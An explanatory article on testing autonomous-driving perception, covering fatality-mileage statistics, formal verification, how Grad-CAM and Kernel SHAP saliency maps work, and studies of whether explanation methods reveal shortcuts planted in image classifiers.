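Scaling laws can help developers decide what data to collect. *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) fitted a separate scaling curve for each category of driving data and kept adding data from whichever category was predicted to bring the largest gain. This method outperformed other selection methods with up to 80 per cent less data. But someone has to define the categories first. If none of them separates roadworks with cones from roadworks without, developers cannot tell from the curves that roadworks without cones are missing from the data.

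### How many miles without a death

Driving on real roads avoids the doubts about simulators, but deaths are rare enough that it takes an enormous distance to measure them. Suppose fatal crashes happen independently, at a constant rate of λ per mile. The chance of having none in n miles is e^(−λn). The 95 per cent upper bound on λ is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

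After 100 million miles without a fatal crash, a fleet's true rate of fatal crashes could still be as high as 3 per 100 million miles. To show that it is no worse than American drivers, at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a fatal crash. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock published this calculation in a 2016 report for the research institute RAND. *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian* (Smith, 2018) quotes their estimate that 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

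Even a safe fleet could easily fail this test. A fleet with half the human death rate would have only a 22 per cent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. One death would not prove the fleet unsafe, but it would raise the distance needed to about 435 million miles. Less serious crashes are more common, so they give usable averages much sooner, as in Waymo's published crash rates.

### Hazards that nobody has met

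A fleet can have a well-measured crash rate and still encounter situations that are new to it. Suppose there are 10,000 types of hazard, such as a ladder in the road or a horse in a tunnel, and the fleet encounters each type once every 10 million miles on average. It then encounters a hazard every 1,000 miles on average. After 10 million miles, the chance that it has not encountered a particular type is e⁻¹, or 37 per cent, so about 3,700 types are still unseen. Together, these turn up about once every 2,700 miles.

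| Miles driven | Types still unseen | Miles between encounters with unseen types |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 3,679 | 2,700 |
| 20 million | 1,353 | 7,400 |
| 50 million | 67 | 148,000 |

The rapid improvement in the table depends on all the hazard types being equally common. If each type were ten times rarer, about 6,100 would still be unseen after 50 million miles, and one of those would turn up every 16,500 miles. Real roads have hazards at both levels of rarity, and some that are rarer still.

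A developer can estimate how often the fleet will meet new types of hazard by dividing the number of types it has met exactly once by the miles driven. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate. In the example, the fleet would have met about 3,700 types exactly once after 10 million miles, which correctly gives one new type every 2,700 miles. The estimate does not indicate what the new types will be.

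A new hazard need not cause an error. If the car handles 99 in 100 new hazards safely, perhaps because it brakes for any large object it cannot identify, they would cause an error about every 270,000 miles. But that share is also an average, and a shortcut could make the car fail on a whole group of related hazards.

### What an update does to the mileage

The 3/n bound applies to a system that does not change. If a developer released new software every month and treated each release as a new system, testing each one over 275 million miles within its month would take about 15,000 cars driving day and night at 25 mph.

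Miles driven on earlier software keep some of their value as evidence, depending on what changed. An update to the passenger screen should leave nearly all of that evidence intact. Retraining the perception model weakens it much more, since changing even the random seed can move up to a third of a classifier's errors to other images. A small change can also affect unchanged parts of the software, as happened when Waymo's new prediction method triggered an older rule about not blocking buses. Developers can replay old recordings to check how the new version handles hazards the fleet has already met, but this does not replace further driving, which might reveal others.

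*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, accepts that it is normally wrong to assume nothing changes. It argues that the calculation is still useful, because a safety claim that fails even under the best possible conditions is certainly too optimistic. It also treats mileage as adding to the evidence from design and testing, since nobody puts a car on the road without some of that evidence.

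Road-test results can change even if the software stays the same. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) compared road tests from different weeks and found more U-turns in some weeks, more large vehicles cutting in, and temporary road changes that made the car slow down. After a statistical correction for these differences, the remaining error in its example was below 1 per cent. As with the other methods, the correction applies to an average.

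### What a reviewer can find

An outside reviewer might have a model's documentation, source code, dataset statistics and weights (the network's trained parameters). The documentation should list where the system is meant to operate, which sensors it needs and any limits the developer knows about. The code shows a planner's inputs, such as the car's own speed, what its training rewards, and every hand-written rule. Two of the faults in Uber's test car were rules that a careful reader could in principle have found and questioned. One delayed emergency braking by one second, and the other deleted an object's past positions when its label changed.

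Dataset statistics can point to broad areas of weakness. In the data that Naumann and colleagues used, 91.8 per cent of the driving was lane keeping and 3 per cent was lane changes. A reviewer would expect the planner to be worse at changing lanes, and when trained on the most data, its average error was 1.54 metres for lane changes and 0.88 metres for lane keeping. But turns made up 5.2 per cent of the data, more than lane changes, and had a larger average error of 1.73 metres, so share of the data alone did not predict how the errors ranked.

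Statistics are much less useful for finding shortcuts. If people have labelled the cones, a reviewer can see that 95 per cent of workers stand near them. But a dataset with 1,000 labelled attributes has 499,500 pairs of attributes, many of which will be correlated for good reasons. A trace left by a camera would have no label. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 would have come with the same documentation, code and dataset statistics, so a reviewer could not have used these to tell which copies would do badly on pixelated images.

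The copies do have different weights, which fully determine what each copy will do with any image, but the weights don't list the features it uses. The pedestrian classifier's weights showed directly how much each feature counted because its only two inputs were already named "crosswalk" and "body shape". The inputs of a real network are pixels. ResNet-50 has more than 24 million parameters, and one in the first layer might multiply the red value at one position in a small patch of the image. The same parameter can help detect the edge of a crosswalk stripe, a railing or a sleeve, depending on how later layers combine the results.

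Comparing two sets of weights is nearly as hard. If an engineer swaps two units in a layer along with all their connections, the file changes but the network gives the same outputs. Researchers can read some of a network's internal features, but not by looking through the numbers. The most practical use of the weights is to run the model. A reviewer who suspects that a detector relies on cones can check with a counterfactual test, but inspecting the weights would not give them a reason to try cones first.

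### What formal verification proves

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system has a stated property for every input in a defined set, including inputs that nobody has tested. For image networks, the property is usually stability, which means that the network's answer for a particular image stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount ε.

The idea is easiest to see in a detector that multiplies each pixel value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds the results and reports a worker if the total is above zero. If no pixel can change by more than ε, the total can't change by more than

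ε · Σ|wᵢ|

Suppose the total for a frame is 3, the absolute values of the weights add up to 200, and ε is 0.01. The total can fall by at most 2, so it stays above zero and the detector reports a worker for every allowed change. In a deep network, software calculates the range of possible values at each layer and passes it to the next. The ranges usually become wider than they need to be, so the software may fail to prove that a network is stable even when it is. More exact methods exist, but they quickly become too slow as networks grow.

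A one-megapixel colour frame has three million values. If each can go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, a successful proof covers 3 to the power of three million versions of the frame, all of which look the same to a person. Erasing the cones would change thousands of pixels by large amounts, so the proof does not cover that image. A detector that reports workers only when it sees cones could therefore pass verification on every frame in the test set. The proof also doesn't establish that the original answer was right, so a detector that misses a worker can be proven to miss that worker in every version covered.

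Engineers can verify how a model behaves under other changes, such as a slight rotation or an overall change in brightness, if they can describe those changes exactly. They can also prove things about a planner, for example that it always leaves enough room to stop, provided that the perception model has described the scene correctly. They would most like to prove that the detector finds the worker in every image that contains one, but this would require an exact mathematical definition of which arrangements of pixels show a road worker. Engineers train a network because nobody can write that definition.

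## How saliency maps are made, and what they show about traffic sign classifiers

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that influenced a network's output. It might help a reviewer find features worth testing, such as traffic cones, that the reviewer couldn't identify from a detector's weights. If the map for a road worker is brightest over the cones, an engineer has a reason to erase them and see whether the output changes. Engineers also use these maps to check classifiers more generally, assuming that a sound classifier relies mostly on the object and a faulty one on the background. A study of traffic signs tested this assumption with two widely used methods, Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP.

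### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) presents a method for convolutional networks, which detect patterns by sliding small filters across an image. The last convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps. Each map is a coarse grid of numbers that measure how strongly a learned feature is present in each part of the image. One feature might respond to red borders and another to leaves, though nobody labels the features.

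The engineer first chooses a class, such as the "wild animals" warning sign. Software then calculates how much the network's score for that class, y, would change if each number in the feature maps rose slightly. These rates of change are called gradients. The average gradient over the Z cells of feature map A_k is that map's weight:

α_k = (1/Z) · Σ ∂y/∂A_k(i, j)

For each cell (i, j), Grad-CAM multiplies the value in every feature map by that map's weight, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero:

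L(i, j) = max(0, Σ_k α_k · A_k(i, j))

Suppose the red-border map has a weight of 0.5 and the leaf map 0.2. A cell on the sign where the border feature has the value 4 gets 2.0, and a cell in the trees where the leaf feature has the value 3 gets 0.6, so the saliency map is bright over the sign and faint over the trees. For a "children" sign, which usually stands in towns, leaves might have a weight of −0.2. The cell in the trees would total −0.6, which Grad-CAM shows as zero, so the trees would be missing from the map even though they lowered the score. Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative values because these probably belong to other classes, and maps that kept them sometimes highlighted more than the chosen object.

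Grad-CAM therefore shows where the network detected features that raise the score of a particular class. The map is coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues mainly used, it is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which software stretches over the whole image. But it is quick to compute, and in one example it closely resembled a map made by the much slower method of covering the image one patch at a time. The researchers also found that people without training could use a more detailed variant, Guided Grad-CAM, to tell a stronger network from a weaker one even when both gave the same answers.

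### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP needs no access to a network's internal features. It hides parts of the image in many combinations and records how the class score changes. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based it on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Kernel SHAP treats regions of the image as the players and the class score as the winnings.

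A region's credit is the average amount it adds to the score when it becomes visible, taken over every order in which someone could uncover the regions:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

M is the number of regions, S is any set of regions that excludes region i, and f(S) is the score when only the regions in S are visible. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the regions in which exactly the regions in S come before region i.

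With only two regions, the sign and the background, the calculation is short. The table gives invented scores for two networks.

| Visible regions | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Background only | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| Sign only | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| Both | 0.96 | 0.96 |

In network A, the sign adds 0.70 if it appears first and 0.86 if it appears after the background, so its credit is the average, 0.78. The background adds 0.10 if it appears first and 0.26 if it appears after the sign, so its credit is 0.18. Together they account for the full score of 0.96. In network B, the sign and the background get the same credits as in A. But hiding the background lowers A's score by 0.26 and doesn't change B's.

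Real images have more regions. With 49 there are about 560 trillion combinations, so Kernel SHAP runs the network on a sample of them and fits a linear model to the scores:

g(z) = φ_0 + φ_1·z_1 + … + φ_M·z_M

Each z is 1 if its region is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The fit chooses the credits that bring g as close as possible to the network's actual scores, measured by squared error. A combination with s visible regions counts in the fit with the weight

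π = (M − 1) / [ C(M, s) · s · (M − s) ]

where C(M, s) is the number of combinations of that size. This gives the most weight to combinations that hide nearly everything or nearly nothing. With 49 regions, all the combinations with one visible region together weigh 12.5 times as much as all those with 24. Lundberg and Lee prove that this weighting makes the linear fit produce the Shapley values. A fit to a sample of combinations approximates them.

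Kernel SHAP estimates how much each region contributes to a score, averaged over different combinations of other visible regions. The estimate depends on what replaces the hidden regions. Lundberg and Lee's definition averages the network's output over everything that could plausibly fill them, given the visible parts. That is hard to calculate, so they suggest treating the regions as independent or replacing hidden ones with a fixed value. Both can produce images unlike anything on a road. Blanking out half the squares in a street scene is itself a distribution shift, so the network's response may not reflect how it handles ordinary images.

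### Maps that hardly depended on the network

A saliency map can look convincing and still have little to do with the network it is meant to explain. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, until all the learned weights were gone. If a map explains what the network has learned, it should change a lot as this happens. In a separate test, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise, and compared their maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

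Maps made from plain gradients and from Grad-CAM changed substantially. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each step back through the network, barely changed even when every layer was random. Maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM by Guided Backpropagation, also barely changed. Maps from both guided methods looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks outlines in a picture without a trained model. Someone who sees the crisp outline of a bird may easily take it as evidence that the network recognised the bird.

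Later work corrected parts of this result. The earliest objection came from Sundararajan and Taly in *A Note about* (2018), which responded to a preliminary version of the study and concerned a method called Integrated Gradients. Nearly 80 per cent of the pixels in a typical image of a handwritten digit are black, and with the usual settings Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel a value of zero. Two maps that share so many zeros will be strongly correlated whatever the networks have learned. When Sundararajan and Taly left those pixels out, the correlation between maps from the trained and random networks fell from nearly 1 to about 0.4. When they also kept the sign of each value, the correlation disappeared. The full version of the study reports results with and without signs, and finds that Integrated Gradients maps can look similar even after their signs have become random. *Investigating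 sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that, of the methods it tested, all those that leave gradients unmodified respond to random weights.

The choice of images matters too. If a picture contains only one object, a trained network and a random one may both produce a map of that object. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one that belonged to a chosen group. Guided Backpropagation highlighted just the espresso when applied to the trained network, but highlighted both objects when applied to a random one. So Guided Backpropagation, which had failed in 2018, can reflect what a network has learned, at least on some tasks.

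*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) identifies two faults in the test. First, random specks score very well because two sets of specks never match, so noisy methods have an advantage. Second, randomising the later layers leaves the earlier ones intact. If those earlier layers detect nothing in a calm lake, a faithful map should still leave the lake dark after the randomisation. Binder and colleagues also blurred the regions that each method rated most important and measured how far the network's score fell. Guided Backpropagation did better than plain gradients on this measure.

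In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) offer two repaired versions of the sanity check. The first averages each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the image to remove noise. The second measures how much more complex a map becomes once the whole network has been randomized. They used the second version to compare ten saliency methods, and none was consistently best across networks and datasets.

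The basic idea of the test still holds after these corrections, because a map that ignores the network cannot help anyone debug it. But a method can pass the test and still fail to reveal a shortcut. Grad-CAM's result shows only that its maps depend on the trained weights. The 2018 comparison did not include Kernel SHAP. That method works entirely from the network's scores, so its maps would almost certainly change whenever new weights changed those scores.

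### Six sets of traffic signs

To tell whether a map's emphasis on the background indicates a shortcut, researchers need to know whether the background was informative. They can rarely be sure of this with real photographs. For *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) generated their own images so that they could choose whether the background was informative.

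The researchers made six datasets of 82 classes of German traffic sign, each with 500 training and 600 test images per class. In three correlated datasets, each sign appears in the surroundings where German traffic rules make it most likely, such as the countryside for wildlife warnings and towns for warnings about children. In the three uncorrelated datasets, the surroundings are random. Within each group of three, one dataset uses a frontal camera, one has moderate variation in camera angle, and one has high variation. Nothing else differs between the datasets.

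The images come from a rendering system described in *Synset Signset Germany* (Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues, 2025). A network trained on more than 200 worn signs adds dirt, scratches and faded colour. A simulator then lights the sign using a panoramic photograph of a real place and adds shadows, blur, lens flare and camera noise. It does not simulate the reflective coating that makes real signs bright in headlights. The team compared the system's output with a standard collection of real German signs and described the gap between them as relatively narrow.

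For the background study, the researchers trained three networks on each dataset: two sizes of the fairly recent ConvNeXt design (Small and Tiny) and the older ResNet-50. They then made saliency maps for 16,400 test images with frontal views and matching backgrounds. For Kernel SHAP, they divided each image into a grid of 49 squares and tried 1,000 combinations of hidden and visible squares, setting the hidden ones to zero.

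The rendering system also records exactly which pixels belong to the sign. This allowed Sielemann and colleagues to calculate a *pixel ratio*, the share of positive attribution that falls on the sign:

pixel ratio = (positive attribution on the sign) / (positive attribution in the whole image)

For both invented networks in the two-region example, the ratio would be 0.78/0.96, or 0.81. If the usual assumption holds, networks trained on correlated backgrounds should have lower ratios. The table gives the averages for networks trained on frontal views.

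| Network | Kernel SHAP, uncorrelated training | Kernel SHAP, correlated training | Grad-CAM, uncorrelated training | Grad-CAM, correlated training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small | 0.659 | 0.633 | 0.547 | 0.587 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.637 | 0.619 | 0.815 | 0.687 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.742 | 0.731 | 0.919 | 0.904 |

With Kernel SHAP, correlated training lowered the ratio in eight of the nine comparisons across networks and camera settings, by at most 2.6 percentage points. The exception was ResNet-50 with high camera variation. With Grad-CAM, correlated training lowered the ratio in seven of the nine, sometimes by much more, but raised it for ConvNeXt-Small with frontal views and for ResNet-50 with moderate camera variation. An engineer who used only Grad-CAM to compare the frontal ConvNeXt-Small networks would have concluded that the one trained on random backgrounds relied more on the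 background.

The two methods also give different figures for the share of attention that falls on the sign. For ResNet-50 trained on uncorrelated frontal views, the share is 74 per cent with Kernel SHAP and 92 per cent with Grad-CAM on the same images. A developer therefore can't set a pass mark for the pixel ratio without tying it to a particular method and network. Anyone using the ratio as a warning while the car is driving would have the same problem.

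Some of the variation may be chance. For ConvNeXt-Small trained on random backgrounds, the Grad-CAM ratio was 0.547 with frontal views, 0.627 with moderate camera variation and 0.561 with high variation. Camera angle does not obviously explain why the ratio would rise and then fall. The confidence intervals are narrow, at most 0.007 either way, but they cover differences between images, not between training runs. Sielemann and colleagues trained three copies of each network to measure accuracy, but appear to have calculated the ratios from one copy. Networks that differ only in their random seed can behave quite differently, as the 50 copies of ResNet-50 did.

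### How little the backgrounds changed the answers

The study also found that reliance on the background had a tiny effect on accuracy. These results are for ConvNeXt-Small with frontal views, averaged over three training runs.

| Training data | Accuracy on matching backgrounds | Accuracy on random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated | 99.89% | 99.80% |
| Uncorrelated | 99.88% | 99.83% |

On 49,200 test images, the network trained on correlated data made about 54 errors with matching backgrounds and 98 with random ones, a difference of 44. The network trained on random backgrounds also made more errors on the random set, 84 against 59, so that set seems to be slightly harder for other reasons. Subtracting this second difference of 25 leaves about 19 errors, or 0.04 per cent of the images, attributable to the learned link between signs and places.

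Across all three networks and all camera settings, networks trained on matching backgrounds did slightly better on matching backgrounds than those trained on random ones. The differences were small but statistically significant (p = 0.0001). On a real road, where wildlife signs tend to stand near trees, this use of context would be a small advantage, but the usual reading of saliency maps would rate the same networks as slightly worse.

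The small effects limit what the study can show. The signs are cropped, centred and mostly easy to read, so the networks rarely needed the background. Context should matter more when the object is hard to see, as in the earlier pedestrian example. Sielemann and colleagues suggest adding rain, snow, fog and more obstructions to the test images. They also studied only one task, with synthetic images. In a harder task, the pixel ratio might change much more for a network that learned a strong shortcut, and Grad-CAM might not reverse the order.

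### Why attention to the background is not proof of a fault

The networks trained on random backgrounds had no link between a sign and its surroundings to learn as a shortcut. Even so, Kernel SHAP placed 34 per cent of ConvNeXt-Small's positive attribution outside the sign. Training on backgrounds that were correlated with the signs raised that share to 37 per cent. An engineer who saw only the 37 per cent might suspect a serious shortcut, although most of that attribution would have been there without the correlation.

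One innocent reason for a network to use the background is that it needs it to detect a sign's outline. A network can only detect an edge by comparing the pixels on either side, and one side of the outline is background. The outline narrows down the possible classes, because nearly all German warning signs are triangular and many prohibition signs are round.

To test this, Sielemann and colleagues trained networks on signs of a single shape, so the outline no longer helped distinguish the classes. They compared these with networks trained on all 82 classes, both with correlated backgrounds and moderate camera variation. For ConvNeXt-Small, training on a single shape raised the Kernel SHAP ratio from 0.647 to 0.689 on circular signs, from 0.583 to 0.657 on triangular ones and from 0.722 to 0.753 on rectangular ones. In the same setting, switching the full training set from correlated to random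 backgrounds raised the ratio by only 0.021, 0.034 and 0.007 respectively.

For every shape, which signs the classifier had to distinguish affected the ratio more than whether a spurious correlation was present. The outline may not fully explain this, because training on one shape also reduced the number of classes from 82 to 25. Either way, changing the task changed the ratio even though the link between signs and backgrounds stayed the same.

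The grid of squares is another source of background attribution. A square that straddles the edge of a sign gets a single value, so some of the sign's attribution is assigned to the background. This might explain why triangular signs had the lowest ratios. Sielemann and colleagues repeated that part of the analysis with squares a half and a quarter as wide. The ratios fell, but triangular signs still had the lowest and rectangular signs the highest.

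Saliency maps normally place a substantial share of attribution on the background, even when it contains no information about the object. In *Lost in Context*, Adhikari, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested Grad-CAM and four other methods on photographs of objects whose backgrounds had been replaced with black. More than 30 per cent of the attribution fell on the black area, and the result was similar when they filled it with noise. Some of this could be spill-over from coarse maps or a response to the object's outline.

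Saliency maps are more promising for comparing networks than for judging one alone. Adhikari and colleagues also compared a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet with one trained on only nine broad classes. Using ScoreCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that does not use gradients, they found that the background received less than 40 per cent of the attribution in the broadly trained network and more than 60 per cent in the other. Misleading backgrounds reduced the broadly trained network's accuracy by 5.8 percentage points and the other's by 14.5, the same ranking that Xiao and colleagues had found. So average attribution can sometimes identify the network that relies more on context. But a developer who can swap the backgrounds can measure the loss of accuracy directly, and hardly needs the maps to make this comparison.

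### Where the influence is, but not what it is

A high pixel ratio does not prove that a classifier uses the right features either. Suppose road crews in the countryside rarely clean signs, so most of the wildlife warnings in a set of real photographs are covered in green algae. A network could learn to identify the sign by the algae instead of the leaping deer. Because both are on the sign, Grad-CAM would highlight the sign and the pixel ratio would be high. The network would fail on a newly installed wildlife sign, and it might also mistake another dirty warning sign for one. The synthetic images largely rule this out because the rendering system applies wear regardless of what a sign means.

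Finer maps would only partly solve the problem, because a saliency map assigns a number to each place in an image, and several properties of the image can share that place. A bright patch over the deer could mean that the network recognises its shape, but it could also mean that the network responds to the amount of black paint, a texture produced by one printing process, or a trace of the camera that happens to be easiest to detect there.

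The map may also highlight the object even when the surroundings determine the label. In an example from Adhikari and colleagues, a network shown a sofa gave labels that described the setting, such as "lakeside", while the Grad-CAM map for its top label was brightest over the sofa.

An engineer can distinguish between these possibilities with counterfactual tests, such as removing the algae from the sign in the image or recolouring the deer without changing its outline. The rendering system makes such edits easy for synthetic signs. But the engineer has to suspect the algae first, and a map that is bright over the whole sign gives little reason to suspect it. Researchers have since planted shortcuts in training data and tested how often people who did not already suspect them could find them using saliency maps.

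## Whether explanation methods find a shortcut nobody suspected

An engineer who suspects that a detector relies on traffic cones can make saliency maps for images with cones and check whether the cones are bright. Finding the shortcut without suspecting it first is harder, because the engineer doesn't know which images to examine or which bright patches matter. Earlier studies disagreed about whether explanations reveal shortcuts. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested suspected and unsuspected shortcuts separately to try to resolve the disagreement.

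### Planting a shortcut

They used three collections of images: X-rays of hands sorted by stage of development, X-rays of knees sorted by severity of arthritis, and photographs of dogs sorted by breed. In each collection, they altered the training images of one class by adding a hospital tag, adding a pattern of stripes, or blurring the background. For the hand X-rays, the altered class was children before puberty. A network could then recognise that class by the hospital tag and ignore the bones.

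To check that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the signal to images that lacked it and that the network had assigned to other classes. The *spurious score* is the share of these images that the network then moved to the altered class. They treated a network as faulty if its score was above 0.85, and as sound if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and every class.

The score comes from a counterfactual test, so it shows what each network relies on without needing an explanation method. An engineer with a real detector could run the same test, but only after thinking to check the tag.

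### What the saliency maps revealed

Adebayo and colleagues tested four saliency methods that had also appeared in the 2018 sanity checks: plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over 50 noisy copies of the image. They compared maps using a standard measure of visual similarity. As a rule of thumb, they treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and anything above 0.75 as high.

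The table gives the results for hand X-rays with the tag. A high number in the first column means that the map correctly picks out the tag, but a high number in either of the other two columns is bad.

| Method | Faulty network, tagged image: similarity to a map of the tag alone | Untagged image: similarity between faulty and sound networks' maps | Sound network, tagged image: similarity to a map of the tag alone |
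|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

An engineer who had a tagged image would see the tag highlighted in both the faulty network's map and the sound network's map, although the tag hardly affected the sound network's answers. On the dog photographs, the plain-gradient map matched the tag alone more closely for the sound network (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). An engineer who treated a highlighted tag as proof of a shortcut would have rejected a sound network.

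Guided Backpropagation was best at highlighting the tag and also the most prone to false alarms. On untagged images, its maps for the networks with and without the fault were nearly alike. This fits the earlier finding that its maps can change very little even when random numbers replace a network's weights.

The untagged images represent the case in which the engineer doesn't know about the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal the shortcut in these images, but their results support this less clearly than they suggest. Every method except Guided Backpropagation scored between 0.32 and 0.42 across the three collections, which is roughly weak similarity on their scale, so the faulty and sound networks produced different maps. This difference may still be of little use, because an engineer rarely has a sound network for comparison, and two sound networks might also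 produce different maps.

All four methods did badly on the blurred backgrounds, even when the images contained the blur. As with the algae on the traffic signs, a map can highlight the right area without showing which property of that area matters.

### Testing concepts and ranking training images

Saliency maps estimate how much each part of an image influences a model's output. *Concept activation* instead measures how much the model's prediction of a class depends on a concept the engineer can name, wherever it appears in the image.

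The engineer collects images that contain the concept, such as a hospital tag, and others that don't. The network processes both sets, and software records its internal numbers at one layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets, and its weights v give the direction in which the internal numbers move when the concept is present. For an image with internal numbers h, the sensitivity of class k to the concept is

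S = ∇f_k(h) · v

where ∇f_k(h) is the rate at which the class score changes with each internal number. Suppose there are only two numbers, the gradient is (0.3, −0.1) and v is (0.8, 0.6). Then S is 0.24 − 0.06 = 0.18, so a little more of the concept would raise the score. The method that Adebayo and colleagues used, TCAV, reports the share of a class's images for which S is positive.

For the hand X-rays, the researchers tested for the planted signals and for parts of the hand and wrist that a radiologist would inspect. TCAV gave fewer false alarms than the saliency maps, and it identified the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them. It had trouble with the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only for the anatomical concepts, the results for faulty and sound networks were statistically indistinguishable, so someone who never thought to test for a tag would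 have had no warning.

*Training-point ranking* looks for the training images that most affected the network's answer to a test image. Retraining the network without each image in turn would take far too long, so the method uses an estimate called an influence function:

I = −∇L(test) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(train)

The two gradients measure how the loss on each image changes with the network's parameters, and H measures the curvature of the total training loss. With a single parameter, gradients of 0.4 and 0.2 and a curvature of 2 give I = −0.04. I is negative, so giving the training image more weight would reduce the loss on the test image. H is too large to work with for a deep network, so Adebayo and colleagues calculated I for a linear model trained to imitate the original.

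When explanation methods ranked training images for a tagged test image, more tagged images appeared near the top if the network was faulty. The engineer again has to choose a tagged test image and notice what the top images share. A common quality check counts how many of the top images belong to the same class as the test image. This check could even mislead the engineer, because tagged training images all come from one class and a faulty network can therefore score well.

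### Two hundred people judge a network

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. Only some participants received a warning about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation | Sound, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, no warning | Faulty, warning |
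|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV results rejected the faulty classifier. Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV results still rated the faulty classifier one point below the sound one. But they rated it 3, the middle of the scale, so most of them were undecided about a classifier they should have rejected. People who saw training images gave both classifiers the same rating.

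### Information that people cannot see

In the most direct reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue that the similarity measure used for saliency maps is hard to interpret. In their own artificial test, an ideal map highlighting a known signal scored 1.000, and a map of pure noise scored 0.965.

They replaced the human reader with a second network that predicts from an explanation whether the classifier is faulty. For each planted signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound classifiers. They trained the second network on explanations of 70 classifiers of each kind and tested it on explanations of the other 30. Its accuracy is the *explainer divergence score*, and guessing would score 50 per cent.

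The classifiers identified simple shapes, and the planted signals were a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image. The table gives the range of scores across the three signals.

| Images | Saliency maps | Training images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes | 72–83% | 80–89% | 71–74% |
| Three-dimensional shapes | 99–100% | 68–87% | 57–72% |

On the three-dimensional shapes, the score for saliency maps stayed above 98 per cent even for images that had no planted signal and belonged to unrelated classes. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those maps that would alert a person to the shortcut. This suggests that saliency maps can contain far more information about a shortcut than people can find in them, even when the signal is spread over the whole image.

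The method isn't yet a way of discovering unknown shortcuts, because a developer who can train 70 classifiers to rely on a signal already knows about it. The second network might also be detecting some other effect of training on altered images. To discover a shortcut, the network would have to recognise classifiers that rely on one it wasn't trained to detect, and the experiments did not test this.

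### Grouping thousands of maps

If only 1 per cent of images contain a tag, an engineer who looks at 50 saliency maps has a 61 per cent chance of seeing no tagged image. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) uses software to sort all the maps into groups, so that the engineer can inspect a few examples from each. Its best-known result, from 2019, was the discovery of a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright notice in the corner of the photograph.

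SpRAy first scores how alike each pair of maps is:

s = exp(−‖h₁ − h₂‖² / 2σ²)

Here h₁ and h₂ are the two maps as lists of numbers, and σ sets how quickly the score falls as the maps become less alike. Software uses the scores to link each map to its neighbours in a network. It then reduces each map to a few numbers so that closely linked maps lie near one another, which should make the groups visible.

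Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy on nine versions of five datasets. In eight of the versions, they made the shortcut very strong and left only ten images in each group that broke the pattern. They wanted SpRAy to label which images contained the shortcut feature, because many repair methods need those labels.

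Five of the nine versions yielded usable labels. The labels were nearly perfect for artificial images where the shortcut was background brightness. For faces, where the shortcut was a watermark's opacity, SpRAy put 30 images into one of the rare groups, but only a fifth of them belonged there. It produced no usable labels for a hair-colour classifier that used gender as a shortcut.

Even the successes required a lot of human help. Automatic grouping almost never worked, so after trying many settings, Delzer and Bender drew the group boundaries by hand on plots of the results. They knew what the shortcut was and doubt that someone who didn't could have found the same groups. Poor labels can also cause a repair method to reduce accuracy. On medical images of follicles, one method raised average accuracy from 72.5 to 79.8 per cent with correct labels, but lowered it to 68.8 per cent with labels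 from SpRAy.

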